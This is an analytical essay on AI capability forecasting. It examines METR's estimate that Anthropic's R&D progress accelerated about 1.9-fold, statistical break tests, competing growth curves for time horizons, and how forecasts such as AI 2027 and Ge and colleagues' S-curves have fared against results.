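METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval is right, the estimate is about four standard errors from no change, so random scatter is unlikely to explain the difference.

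METR's own judgment is less precise. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, but the result also depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

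The estimate depends heavily on which models are included, and it drops to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Low early scores would make Anthropic's later growth look too steep. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR couldn't rule out overfitting to the benchmarks, which would inflate the recent scores.

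Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give lower estimates than METR. The blogger thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the September card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from a card for a Haiku model. Earlier in the year, a commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, interpreted the Opus 4.7 card as showing that the model still followed the earlier straight-line trend.

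These differences don't prove that progress kept accelerating between the reports, because the estimates share most of their data. METR's higher figure comes partly from adding unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the report) that finished training between July and October 2026.

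Updating the estimate with every new model creates another version of the search problem, because someone who repeats a test after each release has many chances to find a significant result even if the growth rate never changes. Vera-Valdés had this problem when testing 432 overlapping periods of temperature data, each ending a month later than the one before. The remedy was again a bootstrap that recorded the highest result across all the periods. METR's result is probably strong enough to pass a stricter threshold, but we can't tell when the speed-up began from the first system card to report it.

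### A jump or a steeper slope?

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a different pattern also fits well. In this version, scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview and then grew 1.63 times as fast as before. If the new slope starts ten weeks after Mythos, to allow time for Anthropic to benefit from using the model, it is 1.69 times the old one. A jump by itself doesn't fit, and dprkay accepts METR's argument against it.

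Several patterns can describe the past year about equally well but lead to different forecasts. The table shows progress since October 2025, measured in years of progress at the old rate. All three patterns in it are set to give the same total in October 2026.

| Pattern | October 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope only (1.9 times the old rate) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
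| Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Jump, then the old rate | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

By October 2028, the first two patterns differ by only half a year of progress at the old rate. For most forecasts, whether the slope changed therefore matters much more than whether there was also a jump.

The estimated slope also depends on which model family is fitted. When dprkay excluded Mythos models and fitted the rest, mostly Opus models, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Both trends can't continue for long, because the Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. Smaller models may be catching up temporarily by learning from the outputs of larger ones. In that case, fitting only Opus models would overstate the lasting growth rate. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026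 and only recently reached about twice the old rate.

Outsiders can't settle this with the published data. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company plans to publish its own analysis.

The same uncertainty makes a fixed twofold threshold awkward for safety decisions. Anthropic's August risk report described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in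 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A break in the slope also doesn't show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and it guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current speed-up. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the break begins. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and estimates in informal polls went as high as a twelvefold speed-up. METR gave the polls little weight.

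### Smooth curves also produce breaks

Progress could speed up a little every month rather than suddenly at a single date. Vera-Valdés proves that, given enough data, a break test will reject steady growth in this case too, and will report a break date even though no break exists. A significant result therefore shows that the growth rate wasn't constant, but not that it changed suddenly.

Two straight lines fit a quadratic curve much better than one, even though the curve has no break. If we fit a straight line to a stretch of the curve, the total squared error grows with the fifth power of the stretch's length. If we split the stretch in half and fit a line to each half, each has 1/32 of the original error, for a total of 1/16. The second line therefore removes about 94% of the error, and an analyst could easily mistake this for strong evidence of a break.

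If evenly spaced data follow a quadratic curve, the best place to split them between two straight lines is the middle. The estimated break date therefore moves six months later with each additional year of data, whereas a real break should stay at about the same date. A useful check is to refit the lines as new models come out and see whether the date moves.

The break that Ho and colleagues found doesn't pass this check very convincingly. The midpoint between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025 is around June 2024, only two months after their break, so a smooth curve could have produced much the same date. TasteVal's break is harder to explain this way because it comes about a year after the midpoint of the data. A smooth curve would produce a break that late only if it bent more sharply than a quadratic, or if the series had many more models near the end.

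More data don't always reveal the shape of the curve. Vera-Valdés tested two smoothly accelerating curves, a quadratic and a gentler one based on *t* log *t*, on 56 years of monthly temperatures. With the linear trend removed, the curves were 97% correlated over that period, so they were hard to tell apart using the data, yet they give different temperatures for 2050. When Vera-Valdés estimated the amount of bending from the data, the standard errors became several times larger.

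Epoch AI included the same *t* log *t* curve in its comparison of AI trends and had the same difficulty. Several accelerating curves predicted each measure about as well as the best one, so Epoch couldn't identify a precise growth rate. There are far fewer AI models than months in the temperature record, and forecasters often want to extrapolate as far ahead as their data goes back.

The way analysts select and date models can also make the trend appear to change. If companies release models more often, records improve in smaller and more frequent steps, which can look like faster progress. Epoch checked for this by interpolating between records day by day, and its conclusions held. Internal models have no release date. If a chart dated public models by their release and internal ones by the end of training, the newest points would appear too early and the slope too steep. If the last model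 in a one-year series were dated three months too early, growth would appear a third faster than it was.

Changes in measurement can also create an apparent break. If early models have scores only on an old task suite and later ones only on a new suite, any difference between the suites can look like a break. An uneven difficulty scale, such as the flat stretch in METR's data between 2 and 30 minutes, can make growth in the time horizon speed up and slow down even when ability rises steadily. An analyst can guard against the first problem by retesting old models on the new suite, and against the second by checking the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks.

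### Do tail measures show the same breaks?

None of these analyses tests for a break in reliability or in performance on the hardest items. Epoch used METR's 50% horizon, while the ECI, Anthropic's version of it and TasteVal combine results into averages. These analyses therefore don't show whether the accelerations of 2024 and late 2025 also happened at the tail.

If the slope β of the success curve stays constant, a break in the growth rate should appear in the 80% and 50% horizons at the same date and with the same ratio. A break in only the 50% horizon would mean the curve had flattened, which faulty task lengths or failures on very short tasks can also cause.

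A break in the 80% horizon would be harder to detect than one in the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon lies 2/β doublings below the 50% horizon, so errors in estimating β add to the scatter. If the estimates of β vary between about 0.6 and 0.8, the gap varies between 3.3 and 2.5 doublings, or by roughly 0.4 doublings either way. In the example with six models a year, this would raise the standard error from 0.85 to about 1.1 doublings a year and reduce the chance of detecting a change from seven-month to four-month doubling from 33% to 22%. Finding no break at 80% in such data would therefore be weak evidence that growth in the 80% horizon had not sped up.

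Few benchmarks of the hardest items stay useful long enough to test for a break. FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared only three months before October 2025 and was saturated within a year of that date. Humanity's Last Exam covers more of the earlier period. The best models scored about 9% when it came out in January 2025, somewhat more than the rough 5% quoted earlier, and 25% by October, a gain of about 0.14 logits a month. The best score then rose about twice as fast, by 0.28 logits a month, to reach 65% by April 2026. But three scores are far too few for a break test, and most of the 2026 results allowed models to use tools, which could explain the whole difference in speed.

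## Has a tail result refuted a growth forecast?

Tail results have refuted the numbers in several forecasts, some too high and some too low, but have settled little about the long-run shape of growth. At the end of 2025, the best 80% horizon was under an hour, while a reader of the chart accompanying the AI 2027 scenario took it to show four hours. A few months later, new models exceeded the ceiling implied by a curve that showed progress already levelling off.

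A growth forecast can be wrong about the level (the value at some date), the rate of growth, or the shape (whether the rate stays constant, rises or falls). One precise result is enough to refute a level. Refuting a rate requires results from different dates, and refuting a shape requires enough of them to show how the rate changed.

### What a forecast has to state

For a fair test, a forecaster has to state a date, an interval, a task set, a reliability level and a scoring rule in advance, because changing any one of them can reverse the verdict. On METR's January 2026 suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of over five hours and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. A forecast of "five-hour tasks by the end of 2025" was therefore right at 50% reliability but too high by a factor of more than seven at 80%. The scoring rule can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours under one rule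 and over 270 hours under another.

A task set is defined partly by the people whose times set the task lengths. For METR, these people are newcomers to a project. Naam finds that AI 2027 overestimated task lengths by more than a hundredfold, but he compares the forecast with requests from OpenAI's own researchers, which is a different test from the one the forecast was built on.

A forecast's interval shows how large a miss has to be to count against it. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a best 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance each of less than 15 hours and more than 40. On a logarithmic scale, this is roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. A result more than two standard deviations away would be below 7.5 hours or above 77. But METR considers values above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, so the suite could have shown that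 her forecast was much too high, but not that it was much too low.

### When is it fair to blame the tasks?

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes a future in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the same people, gives the actual best score as 74.5%.

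Other forecasters also expected too high a score. Respondents to an AI Digest survey, analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, expected the best score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's grading blamed part of the miss on faulty tests. OpenAI's later audit gives this some support. It found 82 faulty problems, which limit the score a model can legitimately reach to about 84%, below what both groups had predicted.

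But the faults explain only part of the miss. If models passed none of the 82 faulty tests, the rise from 72% to 74.5% of all problems was a rise from 86% to 89% of the sound ones, which increased the odds of solving a sound problem by about a third. The predicted rise to 85% of all problems would have more than doubled the odds of success. Measured in logits, progress was about a third of what AI 2027 predicted after this correction, up from about a sixth before it.

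Blaming the tasks is fair if the fault exists regardless of the forecast and is large enough to explain the miss. The forecaster must also apply the same standard to successes. Claude Mythos Preview's later 93.9% is also above the honest maximum, so someone who discounts the 74.5% because of bad tests can't accept the 93.9% at face value.

The defence is much more convincing if the forecaster names the problem beforehand. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) warned that METR's suite might not measure horizons beyond about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6's interval later ran from 5 to 66 hours, and calling that result inconclusive relied on a concern raised in advance.

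### Four curves that fit the same data

Even a perfect record of past results may not show which growth curve is right. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves to AI models' ability over time. A straight line in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve means growth keeps speeding up, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve approaches a ceiling.

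All four models fitted about equally well. Moss estimated how well each model would predict a result that wasn't used to fit it, and the scores differed by at most about six points. The models' predicted probabilities of success and failure were also almost equally accurate.

The table shows when each curve reaches two 50% horizons. Moss included 125 years because it is one suggestion for the horizon an AI would need to take over coding completely.

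| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

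The linear and quadratic curves reach the 125-year horizon more than two and a half years apart. The past data favor neither curve, so a forecaster who chooses between them is relying on a prior belief about how AI progress works.

Future results can distinguish the curves, but only at certain dates. If a model reaches a one-month horizon before March 2028, that counts against the linear curve. If none has by the end of October 2028, that counts against the quadratic curve. If the first model to do so gets there between those dates, the result fits both curves. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact, so the period in which a result would fit both curves is probably longer.

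A forecast of a one-month horizon also needs to define "month". With the 4.3-month doubling time that Moss estimates for the linear curve, Opus 4.5's horizon of just over five hours would grow to 167 hours, a working month, by about September 2027. The projected date of September 2028 fits only if a month means all of its roughly 720 hours. The choice of definition moves the date by about nine months, almost as much as the choice between the linear and the quadratic curve.

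Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the models, and the curves' scores were even closer together. The longer record also has a visible kink that no single smooth curve captures well. Moss also tried a fifth curve, which goes to infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed the initial assumption about that date.

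### The case for levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues had tried an S-shaped curve too, but found that its midpoint lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that had set records between GPT-2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and fitted

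h(t) = γ σ(δ₁t + δ₂),

where *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. They found that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

The ceiling γ is twice the horizon at the midpoint, because σ equals one half there. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the midpoint, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released a month after it, had one of 110 minutes. Doubling those horizons gives a ceiling of about 3 to 3.7 hours.

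Horizons are longer on METR's January suite. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed suites, so the last two rows raise the ceiling by 55% for the comparison with later models.

| Model | 50% horizon | Implied ceiling on the same suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 3 to 3.7 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 h | 4.7 to 5.7 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | At least 16 h | 4.7 to 5.7 h |

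Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling when the paper appeared in February 2026, but the interval for the model's horizon started at 1 hour 49 minutes, so that result alone proved little. Opus 4.6 stays above the ceiling even if its true horizon is only seven or eight hours, as some of Barry's corrections suggest. Mythos Preview's horizon is about three times the ceiling.

The paper concludes that progress is "plateauing or possibly linear", but linear growth does not fit the results either. The best horizon grew by about ten minutes a month between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At that pace, it would have been about three and a half hours in April 2026, or about five and a half hours on the January suite.

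### Why squared error in minutes favors the S-curve

Ge and colleagues measured each curve's fit by its mean squared error in minutes. Their S-curve had an error of 27, and METR's exponential curve had an error of 340. The measure depends almost entirely on the few models with the longest horizons, so the S-curve's advantage is less decisive than it looks.

Suppose one curve predicts a horizon of 324 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, twice the true value of 162. Its squared error is 162², or about 26,000. If another curve predicts zero minutes for GPT-4 instead of four, its squared error is 16. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is one doubling and the second is infinite.

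METR's score of 340 is an average over 15 models, so the total is about 5,100. A single error of 71 minutes on the last model, once squared, would account for all of it. A curve that bends at the right moment to fit the two or three newest models therefore scores much better, even if it fits the previous six years badly.

Squared error in minutes would be reasonable if every horizon had the same measurement error in minutes. But METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which is a few minutes for GPT-4 and more than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An error on a log scale treats the two models much more equally. METR also fitted its curve to logarithms, so the comparison uses a measure the curve wasn't fitted to minimize. The authors acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a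 rigorous forecast themselves.

### The model with two S-curves

The same paper contains a second model that is harder to refute. It treats a model's horizon as the product of its base ability, which comes from training on large amounts of text, and an extra factor for reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t)).

Base ability and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve, and reasoning counts only for models trained to reason. Base ability passes its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. On this view, reasoning kept growth looking exponential while base ability flattened.

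Up to about 3 July 2026, this model gives roughly the same horizons as METR's long-run exponential trend, so no result before then could have favored one over the other. Both gave horizons that were too low for early 2026. Starting from GPT-5's value on the January suite, the trend's seven-month doubling time gives just under eight hours in April 2026, half of Mythos Preview's minimum.

Progress since July doesn't look like a plateau. In METR's November 2026 report, horizons double about every 3.6 months. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal capability index has grown about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15.

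The logarithm of a single S-curve always bends downwards, so its percentage growth rate can only fall. The same is true of any product of S-curves, including the simplified one for which Ge and colleagues prove that progress eventually levels off. In their approximation, the growth rate falls steadily from the first midpoint to the last. A shortening doubling time, such as the one seen since 2024, therefore contradicts these versions. It does not contradict the model with reasoning, because the "1 +" in that model's formula allows growth to speed up for a while when reasoning arrives.

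A defender can rescue the forecast again by adding a third S-curve. Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau without new breakthroughs, and leave it to others to judge whether to expect any. If AI is now speeding up AI research, a defender could call that the next breakthrough. The claim is testable only if someone says beforehand what would count as a breakthrough and how long growth could continue without one.

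### AI 2027's chart and the missing four hours

AI 2027 predicted accelerating growth and illustrated it with a chart of the 80% horizon. In August 2025, after METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter under tdko's post read the chart's curve as showing four hours at the end of the year. The commenter doubted that any model would come close, and none did. Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes on the original suite, 3.2 doublings short of four hours, and 42 minutes on the January suite, 2.5 doublings short.

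Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that the chart showed a simplified version of the team's model. He apologized and said it was reasonable to judge the team by the chart. The underlying model had produced many possible trajectories, and he argued that GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the central one among those that reach full coding automation in March 2027.

The later grading supports him on this point. The AI Futures Project found that the 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of that central trajectory, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the chart, which contained an error. Lifland had pointed to the trajectory in August, so the team didn't pick it after seeing the full year's results.

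The four-hour figure is harder to verify than the miss. If pace is measured from April 2025, a pace of 0.66 means the chart's curve reached the real year-end level around the start of October. To get from 42 minutes to four hours by the end of December, the curve would have had to double about every five weeks. The commenter may have read too high a value off the chart, but the curve was still clearly well above the results.

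Matching the central trajectory in 2025 doesn't confirm that growth accelerates, because over nine months a gently accelerating curve is nearly the same as an exponential with the right doubling time. The latest result can also sway people in either direction. A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, noted a likely return to seven-month doubling in response to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 came out the same month.

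In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes (Naam gives about four hours). That is more than four times Opus 4.5's 42 minutes, after less than five months. Accelerating growth would produce a jump like this, but so would a single unusually good model on a steady trend.

A clearer test will come at the end of 2026, when the central trajectory predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Reaching that from Mythos Preview would require the horizon to double roughly every seven weeks. If it doubles every 3.6 months instead, it will be about 17 hours by then. The two predictions differ by almost three doublings, which is enough to distinguish them even with large measurement errors, provided that METR has enough tasks of the right length.

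The team's newer model, adjusted to match the scenario's speed, gives horizons of about a year by the same date. That is about 17 times as long as three weeks, so a forecaster testing "AI 2027's prediction" has to specify which of the two forecasts they mean.

### From behind schedule to five months ahead

In February 2026, the authors put overall progress on their quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the progress forecast for the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would take 51 months, so events forecast for the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. The authors moved this estimate to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

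The 65% is averaged by category because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Taking the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, while its market value and AI's boost to research were behind.

By August, the team had stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much growth should accelerate. Kwa has pointed out that one parameter in the team's model, which sets how much easier each doubling is than the last, can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.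 Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and also use revenue.

Three months later they moved their forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI in 2027 that would let a company do without its human researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

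The main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. If AI accounts for about 80% of the 1.9-fold speed-up, as METR guesses, it alone contributes a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The update puts this five months ahead of the scenario. thezvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance.

Progress can be behind AI 2027 on most measures of 2025 and ahead of it on AI-driven acceleration in late 2026, because these are different quantities at different dates. But the new comparison is based mostly on one company and on METR's guess about causes. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3, and 80% of that acceleration gives a factor of only 1.24. The "five months ahead" figure is therefore much less certain than the missed level on the chart, and it doesn't show whether 80% horizons have caught up.

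### Forecasts that were too low

The more cautious forecasts have done no better by the same standard. The best known, from Kwa and colleagues, has the time horizon doubling every seven months, which implied a one-month horizon around 2030. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was at least one doubling above that line, even when the line starts from GPT-5. Measurement error could explain a gap of one doubling for a single model, but the shorter doubling times since 2024 also suggest that the forecast was too slow.

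Cole Wyeth, commenting under tdko's posts in 2025, expected exponential growth to turn into an S-curve soon. He predicted that models would fall behind even the slower trend, a doubling every seven months, before they could do tasks of 8 to 16 hours. The forecast had no date, but it could be tested because it specified a trend and a range of task lengths. It failed when Opus 4.6 reached that range in February 2026, by which time seven-month doubling from GPT-5 would have given a little over six hours.

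Cotra's median forecast of a 24-hour horizon can't be checked until the end of the year, but she soon doubted it, partly because of results on the hardest tasks in METR's suite. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. These counts show progress without relying on a fitted curve, but they don't measure the 50% horizon.

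A qualitative forecast can be even harder to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra's mid-year review, revisits her prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

Redwood Research also underestimated progress. In its 2025 post, it expected full automation of AI research before 2028 only if a large breakthrough broke the trend. By 2026, its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the doubling time during 2025 at about 3.5 months and called Opus 4.6 better than expected, even after Opus 4.5. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a forecaster there had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.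 The factor of 1.7 derived from METR's estimates is well above that range, but the low case of 1.24 is inside it, so this forecast looks wrong but has not been refuted.

### Level, rate or shape

The table judges each forecast only against results up to November 2026.

| Forecast | Level | Rate | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues' seven-month doubling | Too low in 2026 | Too slow since 2024 | A constant rate since 2019 looks wrong, exponential growth at a faster rate doesn't |
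| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | Ceiling refuted | Refuted | Refuted, because growth sped up |
| Ge and colleagues' model with reasoning | Too low in early 2026 | Too slow in early 2026 | Open, and a new S-curve can always rescue it |
| AI 2027's chart of the 80% horizon | Refuted for the end of 2025 | Too fast in 2025 | Open |
| AI 2027's central trajectory | Met in 2025, next test at the end of 2026 | Met in 2025 | Open |
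| AI 2027's 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Missed, partly because of faulty tests | Too fast | None stated |
| Wyeth's early S-curve | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted for horizons up to about 16 hours, open beyond |
| Cotra's 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Probably too low, not yet due | Probably too slow | None stated |
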